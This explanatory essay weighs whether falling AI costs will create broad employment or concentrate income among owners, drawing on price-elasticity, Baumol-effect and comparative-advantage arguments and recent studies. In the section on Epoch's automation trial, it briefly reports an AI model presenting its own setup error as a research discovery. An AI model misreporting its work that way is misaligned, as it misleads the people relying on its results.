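# Will cheaper AI create work for nearly everyone, or a rich elite served by low-paid workers?

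## What cheaper AI work could do to jobs and incomes

Artificial intelligence can now do many of the thinking tasks that office workers are paid to do, and the price of using it is falling fast. Some economists expect that lower prices will leave people with more money to spend, and that this spending will create jobs for nearly everyone. Others expect the income to go to a few owners, with most other people serving them for low pay. David Ricardo took both sides of this dispute in the early nineteenth century. The answer depends on who has the income to benefit from lower prices, whether people will pay for a human to serve them, and what determines those workers' pay.

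*AI work* means thinking tasks, such as writing, analysis, coding and advice, that AI does instead of a paid person. A landlord who used to pay a solicitor to draft a lease and now uses a chatbot is buying AI work. *Owners* are people whose income comes mainly from capital, such as shares, land, computing equipment and firms. This includes a founder living on dividends but not a nurse with a small pension fund.

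### How cheap AI work has become, and how good

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the lowest cost of reaching a given test score at different dates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) uses five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and estimates that this cost falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's model o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for $0.0004 a question. Costs fall fastest, by 66% a quarter, when a level of performance is new. Two years later, they fall by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability only until competitors catch up.

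The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen about as fast on simulated office work as on exam questions. WorkBench is a set of 690 office tasks involving a calendar, an inbox, customer records and a project board. GPT-4, the best model in March 2024, completed 43% of them. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 98%, and Qwen3.5, a free-to-download Chinese model, beat GPT-4's level at about a hundredth of the cost. Some of the gain in scores is not real progress. Styles and Miller corrected faults in the test, which alone raised GPT-4's score by eight points, and newer models may have seen the published answers in training. The best AI has not become cheap either. Fable 5 cost about 36 cents a task, slightly more than the much older GPT-4-turbo.

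Price lists show a gentler fall. AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the price per token fell 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026, with capability held fixed and heavily used models given more weight. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a fall of about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a wide margin of error and no fall in the last six months. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. Much of the disagreement arises because the measures reflect different buying habits. Epoch's number fits a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's describes list prices across all models on sale. A firm that stayed with one model saved very little, because the prices of existing models hardly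 moved. Still, even a fall of 40% a year would cut a price by more than 90% if it lasted five years.

Estimates of how much of a job such AI can do vary widely between tests. The best model on the leaderboard of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scores 75.5% on multi-hour assignments in banking, law and consulting, though Mercor sells services to AI developers and has an interest in the result. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) found that the model GLM 5.2 matched or beat human experts on 57% of business and finance tasks (interval 38% to 75%). In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose harder tasks in chip design, law, finance and biology to challenge the strongest systems, and the top score is 12%.

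Epoch gave AI models its own staff's tasks and graded the results as it would an employee's work. The leading models met 65% of the requirements, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), but a manager would have sent back every piece of their work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its runs could return no answer, and then reported the failures as a discovery about the models under study. Newer models also fell short of the employee standard in the tests described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Yet Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because AI now usually gets it right the first time, and it has partly automated that step. AI will probably spread through work this way, taking on one task at a time as it becomes good enough at each. Its reach is limited for now because,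 as *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) points out, using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs, alongside dealing with the physical world and with other people.

### From a cheaper task to a new job

The hopeful argument is that when AI makes a task cheaper, a firm's costs fall and it lowers its prices. People can then afford more, and their new spending pays for new jobs. A hypothetical example shows where this argument can fail.

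An accounting firm charges a shopkeeper $400 for her yearly accounts. Staff are paid $200 to sort the records and draft the accounts, and $100 to check the draft and discuss it with her. Rent and software cost $60, leaving $40 in profit. AI then does the sorting and drafting for $20. The firm's costs fall from $360 to $180 if the draft is good. If the draft resembles the 65% work in Epoch's trial, checking it takes longer, which cancels some or all of the saving.

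Whether the shopkeeper gets any of the $180 depends on competition. If rival firms have the same software, they will undercut one another until the price is near $220. If the firm has no serious rivals, it can keep charging $400, and its profit rises from $40 to $220. (The AI company could also raise its own charge and take the gain.) When this happens across an economy, the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, falls. The rest goes to owners. In a country that earns $100 and pays $60 of it in wages, the labour share is 60%.

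If the price does fall, the shopkeeper's money buys more, so her *purchasing power*, or real income, rises. Someone on $1,000 a week whose usual shopping drops from $1,000 to $900 can buy about 11% more without a pay rise. The clerk who used to sort the records faces the same lower prices, but they may be little help without a wage.

The shopkeeper may respond by buying more accounting, perhaps monthly accounts instead of yearly ones. *Price elasticity* measures this response as the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 2%, the elasticity is 2 (economists often drop the minus sign). When a product gets cheaper, total spending on it rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The rise in spending is known as the Jevons paradox, and it happened with coal in nineteenth-century Britain. Alex Imas, an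 economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, gave insulin as an example of a weak response in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Food is another example, since people stop eating once they have had enough. So far, total spending on software seems to have risen as software got cheaper, as it did with coal.

An elasticity of 1 would not save the accountants' jobs, though. Staff time per set of accounts has fallen from $300 to $100, so the firm has to sell three times as many sets to keep the same people busy. Tripling sales with a price cut of only 45% takes an elasticity of roughly 1.8. For comparison, Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that an index of what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic per token had fallen 48% from its February 2026 peak by late October. For two months running, businesses used more tokens while their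 total spending stayed flat. That implies an elasticity of about 1 if price alone drove the extra use, but firms were also switching to cheaper models and running longer jobs, so this estimate is rough.

If the shopkeeper doesn't want more accounts, she has $180 left to save or spend on other things. A person's *marginal propensity to consume* is the share of an extra dollar that they spend. It is 0.95 for a cleaner who spends 95 cents of that dollar and 0.02 for a billionaire who spends two cents. *Income elasticity* is the percentage change in spending on something when the buyer's income rises by 1%. If the shopkeeper spends 1.5% more on restaurants when her income rises by 1%, her income elasticity for restaurants is 1.5. New jobs appear where income elasticity is high and the work still needs people.

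A shift of income from cleaners to billionaires therefore lowers consumer spending, at least at first. The extreme case is *demand collapse*, a fall in output because income has moved from people who spend it to people who neither spend nor invest it. For example, laid-off analysts stop buying cars, and the shareholders who now receive the equivalent of their salaries leave the money idle. Imas told Patel that this requires owners to reach a hard limit on what they want to consume and also to turn down every chance to invest. Both Imas and Phil Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, find that combination very implausible in a world where AI keeps creating new things worth building. Their argument is persuasive about output but less reassuring about jobs, because owners might invest in a data centre that robots build and run, which would add to output but pay hardly any wages.

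The same problem applies to ordinary shoppers' spending. They could spend what they save on a massage or on a new machine-made product that nobody has thought of yet, and Trammell expects most of the money to go to the machine-made products. Any new jobs may also pay less than the old ones, as telephone operators found when automatic exchanges replaced them.

### Why a carer's pay can rise with a factory's output

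Much of the hope for new jobs rests on work that people want from other people, which three overlapping terms describe. *Personal services* are work done directly for the recipient, such as care, cleaning, cooking, driving, teaching or hospitality. *Servant work* is household tasks that a family pays someone else to do, from a live-in maid's chores to a courier's delivery of groceries ordered through an app. The *relational sector* is Imas's name for goods and services that buyers value partly because a human provides them. His example is a patient who would pay more to have a doctor deliver the diagnosis and offer support, even if AI had done everything else. A nanny's work can fit all three terms. The grocery courier's probably falls outside the relational sector, since few customers would mind if a robot brought the bags, and that makes the courier much easier to replace.

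Services like these tend to get more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. The *Baumol effect*, named after the economist William Baumol, is the rise in the relative price of work whose productivity grows slowly when rising productivity elsewhere pushes up wages. For example, a factory worker might make 10 chairs a day and a carer 5 home visits, each earning $100 a day. Labour costs $10 a chair and $20 a visit, so a visit costs as much as two chairs. If new machines let the factory worker make 20 chairs a day and the factory doubles the wage to $200, the labour cost of a chair is still $10. The carer still makes 5 visits a day, but will leave for the factory unless care also pays $200. At that wage, a visit costs $40, as much as four chairs.

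| | Output per day | Daily wage | Labour cost of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory worker, before | 10 chairs | $100 | $10 |
| Factory worker, after | 20 chairs | $200 | $10 |
| Carer, before | 5 visits | $100 | $20 |
| Carer, after | 5 visits | $200 | $40 |

The factory worker can afford the more expensive visit, which takes a fifth of a day's pay, as it did before. A pensioner whose income stayed at $100 a day now spends two-fifths of that on the visit.

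All of this depends on the factory needing workers. The carer's wage rose because the carer could have taken a job there. If the new machines made chairs without workers, factories would not compete to hire the carer, and the laid-off chair makers would be looking for care work. Visits might then get cheaper because carers were paid less. The two sides of the larger dispute can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about whether enough employers elsewhere will compete for service workers.

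### Four places the economy could end up

Four outcomes mark out the range. The table follows a bookkeeper whose old job has gone to AI.

| Outcome | Who has paid work | What most people live on | The bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass employment | Nearly everyone who wants it, in many kinds of job | Wages that keep up with average living standards | Manages the finances of six small firms, with AI keeping the ledgers, and earns more than before |
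| Well-paid human services | Nearly everyone who wants it, mostly in work where buyers want a person | Wages that keep up with average living standards | Retrains as a tutor; families of ordinary means pay well for the lessons |
| Feudal split | Most people | Low wages for serving a small group that owns most income-producing wealth | Keeps house for a family that lives on its shares, and cannot save enough to buy any |
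| Little paid human work | Few people | Dividends, state payments, relatives, or very little | Finds no employer; lives comfortably or badly depending on who shares in the income from AI |

*Mass employment*, strictly defined, means that nearly everyone who wants a job has one at pay that keeps up with average living standards. An economy of well-paid human services would count as one form of it. That service economy has its own row because it also depends on people still wanting human company and attention after machines have taken over most other work. In a *feudal split*, a small group owns most income-producing wealth and most other people live by serving it for low pay. The jobs could be the same as in the well-paid service economy, such as nannies, tutors and cooks, but the workers would earn less and could not afford to hire one another.

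In *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, Brynjolfsson and Unger (2023) describe a future in which AI creates a small skilled elite and a large class of poor service workers without causing mass unemployment. In this scenario, AI pushes people out of whole industries and into low-paid jobs as hospital orderlies, nannies and doormen.

The employment rate can stay the same while income shifts from workers to owners. Suppose a country has 100 adults, of whom 10 are owners and 90 are workers earning $60,000 each. National income is $9 million, so the labour share is 60%, and each owner gets $360,000. AI then doubles national income to $18 million at constant prices, while competition for service jobs pushes workers' pay down to $50,000. All 90 workers still have jobs, so the employment rate stays at 90%. Average income has doubled from $90,000 to $180,000, but the labour share has fallen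 to 25%, and each owner now gets $1.35 million.

A low employment rate would be strong evidence of an economy with little paid human work, but a high rate is consistent with any of the other three outcomes. To tell those three apart, researchers would need to compare typical pay with average income and track who owns the wealth that produces the income that doesn't go to workers as pay.

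## The case that lower prices create work for nearly everyone

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued this case since 2023. In an essay that year, summarised by Fortune (2023), he argued that higher productivity lowers prices, which leads to extra spending and economic growth. Wages also rise, he wrote in a passage quoted by NAB Amplify, because technology makes people more productive. By October 2025 he was arguing that even if AI did destroy all the jobs, it would flood the economy with output, and things that once cost $100 would sell for a penny (interview reported in Burleigh, 2025, *Billionaire investor Marc Andreessen says AI destroying jobs and making everyone poor*).

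Andreessen thinks the fear of job loss rests on the *lump-of-labour fallacy*, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do leaves less for people. His colleague David George sets out the argument at length in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026). He points out that farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2% by 2017. Farm output almost tripled, and workers moved into factories, offices, hospitals and eventually software. When food got cheaper, people spent more on housing, health, travel and pets.

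Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI, and *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that public fear of job losses is bad for those investments. But George's farming history is sound, and it shows that the amount of work isn't fixed. The optimists need further arguments to show that people, rather than machines, will do the new work.

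### When a halved price creates jobs

The economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, a pattern now called the Jevons paradox. Optimists expect the same of labour. If a product takes less labour to make, people may buy so much more of it that total labour rises. Lichtenberg quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who says that Excel made financial analysis available to many more businesses and so did not reduce the need for accountants. George estimates that the result in America was a loss of about 1 million bookkeepers and a gain of 1.5 million financial analysts. Those totals can't show how many of the new analysts owed their jobs to spreadsheets, or whether any of them used to be bookkeepers.

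Cheaper AI leads people to use more AI. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that coding agents' token use rose from 41,000 per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October as prices fell for a given quality, though it could not establish how much of the rise the price caused. *Position* (2026) favours taxing AI tokens but, because of this effect, suggests delaying the tax until AI has transformed economic growth. But using more AI doesn't guarantee more work for people. George's own example of cheap energy shows this, since fossil fuels gave the world plastics but also put whalers and woodchoppers out of business.

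The effect on workers depends on price elasticity. Suppose 100 translators produce 1,000 documents a week, which sell for $200 each. AI then halves the labour each document needs, and competition halves the price to $100.

| Price elasticity | Documents sold per week | Translators needed | Customers' weekly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100 | $200,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 | $141,400 |
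| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | $200,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 200 | $400,000 |

When the price halves, the small percentage changes compound, so sales grow by a factor of two raised to the power of the elasticity. Each document now takes half the labour, so sales have to double to keep everyone busy, and jobs rise only when the elasticity is above 1.

The example favours the optimists because it treats labour as the whole cost. When the price also covers rent, software and profit, as at the accounting firm, demand must be more elastic to keep the same number of jobs. If labour made up only half of the original $200, saving the 100 jobs would take an elasticity of about 2.4.

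### Cotton, steel and cars

The most careful version of the case relies on the fact that elasticity can change as a product gets cheaper. In *AI and Jobs* (2018), James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, tries to explain why manufacturing employment rose alongside automation for over a century and then fell as automation continued. He starts from the idea that people value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth is expensive, a family buys one set of clothes per person. As the price falls, it buys a second set, and later curtains. A price cut creates a lot of new demand when prices are high, because most of these uses are still out of reach. Once the family has all the clothes and curtains it wants, another price cut adds very little demand.

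In Bessen's model, employment equals the quantity people buy divided by output per worker, and competition keeps the price equal to the labour cost. A 1% gain in productivity therefore cuts both the labour in each unit and the price by 1%. The lower price raises sales by a percentage equal to the elasticity of demand, so employment changes by the elasticity minus one, in percent, if incomes stay the same. The last two columns below apply that rule to Bessen's estimates.

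| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Job effect of a 1% productivity gain, early | Job effect, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | +1.13% | −0.98% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | +2.49% | −0.84% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | +5.77% | −0.85% |

During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton mills rose nearly 30-fold while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed over three times as much labour. Part of the increase in consumption came from a bigger and richer population. But the number of production workers in broadwoven textile mills later fell, from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports took some of those jobs, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology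 and changing demand.

Bessen's demand curves explain at least 98% of the variation in demand per person, but a flexible curve will usually fit a series that moves in one direction for a century or more. The rise and fall in employment is better evidence, because it is in the record whether or not his model is right. Still, the three goods he studied were all physical and became cheap enough for nearly everyone, and he accepts that AI may enter markets with a different pattern.

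The hopeful reading is that demand for much of what AI makes cheaper today will grow as prices fall, as demand for cotton did after 1810. Plenty of people who could use a lawyer, a tutor or an accountant never hire one. Bessen gives the example of software that searches legal documents for evidence, which spread quickly while the number of paralegals grew.

### Automating part of a job

The paralegals kept their jobs because the software did only part of their work. Bessen found that by 2010 automation had eliminated only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service (boarding-house keepers) or because a different technology replaced it (telegraph operators). Automation was extensive over those sixty years, but nearly all of it was partial.

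Partial automation can make the remaining work more valuable. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of radiologists. AI now beats them at reading chest X-rays, but someone still has to talk to the patient, coordinate with the other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. If instant readings let a hospital take more patients, it will need more of this work done.

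But the more of a job AI does, the more sales have to grow to keep the same number of people employed. Sales have to grow tenfold if AI does 90% of the work, and a hundredfold if it does 99%. If AI does all of it, no amount of demand will preserve the jobs, as Bessen says. In 2018 he expected AI to stay well short of that for 10 or 20 years because it failed "miserably" at many human tasks. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the leading models don't meet Epoch's employee standard, which suggests that AI can't yet do all the work in most jobs.

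### More people doing expert work

A job that survives may still pay badly. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, argues that pay depends on expertise, meaning skill that a task requires and few people have. For example, American air traffic controllers earned a median of $132,250 in 2022 and crossing guards earned $33,380, although both jobs involve preventing collisions. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024), he writes that computers took over rule-following office work and pushed people who would once have done it into low-paid services. AI could reverse this by guiding people with some training through decisions that only doctors, lawyers or software engineers make now.

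Autor's example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an extra master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. This growth came mainly from new training programmes and a long fight with the doctors' lobby, though electronic records helped. The example shows that a country can open expert work to more people and pay them well, but that good software isn't enough to bring this about.

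Early experiments suggested that AI helps less skilled workers catch up. Autor cites a trial by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%, and the weakest writers with ChatGPT did about as well as the median writer without it. In a study of customer service, new staff with AI reached in three months a standard that otherwise took ten. But Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues in which only experienced programmers became more productive, even though beginners used AI for more of their code (37%, compared with 27%).

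Autor presents his argument as a possibility, "not a forecast", and his own examples show how it could go wrong. Radar made air traffic controllers valuable because using it takes training, while satellite navigation made London cab drivers' years of memorising streets nearly worthless because anyone can follow it. A nurse's training is similarly valuable if she needs it to catch an AI's mistakes, but if the AI stops making mistakes, that skill loses nearly all its value, as the cab drivers' knowledge did.

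### If AI becomes better at everything

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith says he thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI outperforms them at every task. He relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that everyone gains when each producer does the work that requires them to give up the least other output. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

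AI has a similar limit, since there is only so much computing power at any time. In Smith's example, a unit of computing can provide either a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Using the computing for the appointment would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, for a total of $2,200.

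In this example, the human doctor's pay depends on the price of computing. As long as engineers will pay $2,000 for the unit, the patient won't outbid them, and the doctor can charge up to $200. If the price falls to $900, an AI appointment leaves the patient $100 better off, so the doctor has to charge $100 or less to compete. At $800 the doctor would have to work for nothing, and below that the patient would choose the AI even if the doctor were free.

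Smith replies to people who expect very cheap computing that abundant AI would make society enormously rich, and that a richer society would keep bidding up the price of AI's best uses. This would protect the doctor only if demand for computing stayed ahead of supply. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold each year, which is not a good sign for Smith's argument, although the fall reflects better software as well as cheaper computing.

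Smith is also more cautious than his title suggests. In his 2026 repost of the essay, he says he meant that good jobs are possible, but only if something limits AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chip factories would do this, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too, and AI's owners could bid up its price until others couldn't afford food. He therefore supports some legal limits on the energy and land that data centres use. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their owners still got rid of most of them when cars offered a better use for city land and human effort. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that horses survived as entertainment, in far smaller numbers, and that the market wage for much human labour could also fall below what a person needs to live. *Why I'm worried about job loss* correctly objects that comparative advantage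 doesn't determine wages or the number of jobs. It ensures that there is something each person is best placed to do, but supply and demand set the pay.

### Higher wages from a smaller share

A falling labour share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer, as Autor and Kausik (2026) show in *Resolving the automation paradox*. Average hourly pay is output per hour multiplied by the labour share. If an hour of work produces $100 and the labour share is 60%, pay is $60. If automation raises output to $130 and lowers the share to 50%, pay rises to $65. With that drop in the share, average pay rises as long as output per hour grows by more than 20%.

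Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. When the actual share is above that level, lowering it raises pay, because the gain in output outweighs the fall in workers' share. To see where real economies stand, they fitted a standard production formula to data on output, hours, capital and labour shares. The data cover the United States from 1954 to 2019 and eleven other rich countries from 1995 to 2020 or 2021.

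They estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve countries. A 1% fall in the American share, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise average pay by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth over the period to the falling labour share, and most of the rest to more capital and better technology. In the other eleven countries the labour share rose slightly on average, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

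These estimates are less reliable than the reasoning behind them. In the simplest version of the formula, the extra output from a lower labour share depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work. That logarithm is about 5.5 if capital per hour is written as 250 dollars, but about −1.4 if the same amount is written as 0.25 thousand dollars. The choice of unit can therefore change the size of the effect and even turn a gain into a loss, which should not happen in a measurement of real wages. Competition is the other weak point, because Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall with the labour share if the share falls because dominant firms use their market power.

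Even if the estimate is correct, it supports a weaker conclusion than mass employment, which requires pay to keep up with average living standards. In the example above, output per hour rises by 30% and pay by 8%, so workers can buy more than before but still fall behind unless they also own some of the capital. Autor and Kausik warn about this, and mention Norway, which puts its oil revenue into a public fund, as a country that has spread such gains widely.

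### What has happened in software

Software offers the best test so far, because programmers took up AI early and use it heavily. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

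The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. With all three, the number of lines of code rose about 17-fold, and developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of related changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install, so most of the gain was lost before release.

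Demirer and colleagues attribute the limited growth in releases to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for a reviewer's time. In their model, even unlimited code would produce only a limited number of extra releases.

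Reviewers are hard to do without, which is consistent with the argument about partial automation. But if each developer puts out 30% more releases, a company can produce the same number of releases with 23% fewer developers. Employment stays level only if demand for releases also grows by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues looked for that demand in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. George cites 60% annual growth in new apps as a sign of an expanding economy, but the usage figures suggest that many of those apps have hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies buy or build for themselves, for which demand could be growing much faster. George reports that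 job advertisements for software developers have risen since the start of 2025, but admits that it is probably too soon to say whether AI is the reason. AI has not yet wiped out programming jobs, but there is little evidence that it has created the demand to sustain them.

Autocomplete raised commits by 85% among the least active quarter of developers and by 21% among the most active, which gives some support to Autor's hopes for less expert workers. This doesn't quite contradict the Utrecht finding, since a less active developer may be experienced but busy with other things.

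### Limited appetite and the speed of change

George concedes in a footnote that people can have enough of some things. A household probably doesn't need a third car, even if cars get cheaper. But he finds it absurd to suppose that people could have enough thinking, with so much left to do in robotics, biotechnology and space. His argument is persuasive for the economy as a whole. Bessen's cotton workers lost their jobs when demand for cloth was met, and Autor notes that agriculture's share of American employment fell from about 35% in 1900 to around 1% in 2022 while whole new fields such as software appeared. Some future spending may go to human company and care, which machines can't easily supply. But spending on space or biotechnology employs people only if they are still needed there. Lichtenberg quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who expects that with AI as capable as people "labor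 itself becomes optional for the economy", and cheaper goods would not prevent that.

The harder objection is that the job growth may not last long. Bessen argues that if demand is elastic and AI leaves some of the work to people, faster progress creates jobs faster, but his model also implies that employment starts to decline sooner. Suppose demand for a service is saturated once its price has fallen by 90%. Output per hour in cotton grew by 3% a year between 1820 and 1900, and at that pace, with steady wages, the price would take 78 years to fall that far. At the 40% a year that Zhu estimates for AI list prices, it would take four and a half. Finished services will get cheaper more slowly than AI itself, because providers still have to pay rent and people still check the work. Even so, an accountant who retrains in 2026 may not get a whole career in a growing industry, as a cotton worker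 could. Bessen limited his optimism to 10 or 20 years partly because he expected rapid cost cuts to saturate markets.

Moving between industries is slow and painful for workers. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) expects workers to face disruptive moves that require new skills, even without mass unemployment. Autor thinks the people whose expertise AI devalues are unlikely to be the ones whose expertise it makes valuable.

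Andreessen expects the change to be slower than people fear, because many American jobs are licensed, unionised or in the civil service. Burleigh reports that Andreessen thinks ChatGPT is already a better doctor than the one most people have, but can't legally practise medicine. This point weakens his argument about prices, because a rule that protects doctors' jobs also protects their fees, so patients don't get the savings that were supposed to create work elsewhere.

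Andreessen also blames recent layoffs on overhiring during the pandemic. In a March 2026 interview covered in *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026), he said that until December AI was not good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. If he is right, the steady employment figures from before then are weak evidence of what better AI will do. George relies on such figures, including one from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper in which, Lichtenberg reports, more than 90% of firms saw no effect of AI on employment over the previous three years.

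## The case that richer buyers will pay for human service

Lower prices leave people with more to spend, but the extra spending creates jobs only where the work still needs people. In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects plenty of such work even if AI can do almost everything, because he thinks that as people get richer, they want more of the things they value partly because a person made or provided them. A parent who wants a human teacher for a child, for example, won't switch to a machine just because the machine improves.

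### How spending could move towards people

The argument is that as AI makes ordinary goods and services cheap, real incomes rise and people soon have as much as they want of many cheap things. They then spend more of their money in the relational sector, where Imas expects demand to grow faster than income. The Baumol effect also raises the share of household budgets that goes to human service.

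Suppose a household with $1,000 a week spends $100 on a tutor and restaurants, and its income elasticity for these services is 1.5. If its real income doubles and the prices of these services stay the same, it will spend about $283 on them, which is 14% of its budget instead of 10%. At ten times the original income, it will spend about $3,160, or 32%. With an elasticity of 1, the share would stay at 10% however rich the household became.

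Imas told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, that the jobs he has in mind are those of nurses, teachers, therapists and baristas, whom customers value as ordinary human company. He doesn't expect everyone to become an artist, and he said truck drivers may lose their jobs because nobody pays for the human part of a delivery. The sectors on his list employ nearly 50 million Americans, but that figure includes workers whom customers never meet, such as billing clerks and dishwashers, and Imas accepts that machines may take over much of their work. The number of jobs that depend on customers wanting a person is therefore much less certain.

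Imas argues only that workers' share of national income will remain substantial, and thinks it could fall while the relational sector grows. If it did, wages could still rise, as Autor and Kausik point out, but they would lag behind average income. Imas could therefore be right about the relational sector in a country that never reaches mass employment.

He limits the argument to rich countries and worries about poorer ones that depend on exporting standard goods. He also told Lichtenberg that the hopeful outcome depends on change happening slowly enough for workers to move into the new jobs.

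### What richer households already buy

Imas's main historical evidence is a 2021 study in *Econometrica* by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri. They modelled the long shift of work from farms to factories and then to services to separate two causes. A family might eat out more often because it has become richer, which is an income effect. Or it might spend more on restaurants because meals out have become expensive compared with groceries and it doesn't cut back much, which is a price effect. As Imas reports, they estimate that income effects explain over 75% of the shift. This helps his case because it suggests that spending could keep moving towards human service even if its relative price stopped rising.

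Comin and his colleagues show that richer societies buy more services, but this doesn't show that they buy more human company. "Services" is a very broad category that includes car insurance and streaming television as well as nursing, and few people care whether a human processes their insurance claim.

Household budgets provide more direct evidence. In the American government's 2022 survey of consumer spending, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth. Imas reports that the gap was much wider for dining out, entertainment and education. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), the economist Joachim Hubmer looked at all consumer spending and found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on products whose supply chains use a lot of labour. Economic growth should therefore raise the demand for labour if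 people who become richer spend as richer people do now.

Comparing rich and poor households at one moment may exaggerate how much spending will shift to human service when the whole country gets richer. Rich households hire help partly because their own time is worth so much more than the worker's. A surgeon can pay for an hour of cleaning with a few minutes' earnings. If everyone's pay rose at the same rate, the surgeon would work just as many minutes as before to pay for that hour, and the cleaner still couldn't afford to hire help.

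### Jobs that outlived the machines

Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, makes a simpler version of the case. In his essay for the group, *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* (2026), he points to jobs that people still do although the technology to automate them has long existed. He concludes that there will always be demand for some jobs that offer "the human touch", and that people will buy more of it as they get richer. Cardiff Garcia, who interviewed him for the group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), introduced this as work that AI cannot do "by definition". That is true, since a machine can't be a person, but it doesn't establish how many customers will pay extra for human service.

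Ozimek gives waiters as one example, arguing that technology could in theory have replaced them over a decade ago, yet America still has 1.9 million. Readers on the Economic Innovation Group's site objected that robots can't yet do everything a waiter does. A screen can take an order and a payment, but someone still has to bring the plates. Diners who choose table service over cheaper counter service may also just want to stay in their seats.

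Musicians are a worse example for him. Their number has grown about two and a half times since 1900, but, as one reader pointed out, the population has grown more than four and a half times. America therefore has roughly half as many musicians per person, even though it is many times richer. Another reader replied that richer people do buy more live music at any given time, but that recordings took away much of the demand, and compared this to the decline of horses.

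Imas gives Starbucks as an example. The company spent years automating its coffee-making and running its shops with fewer staff, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that "small details and hospitality drive satisfaction". But the company also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra baristas.

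Ozimek accepts that AI may increase inequality. He argues that the growth it brings would also provide the money to share income more widely, which he calls "a political challenge, not a policy or economic challenge". His case depends heavily on that sharing, because a laid-off analyst may still prefer human waiters but can't pay for their service without an income.

### What people will pay for a human's work

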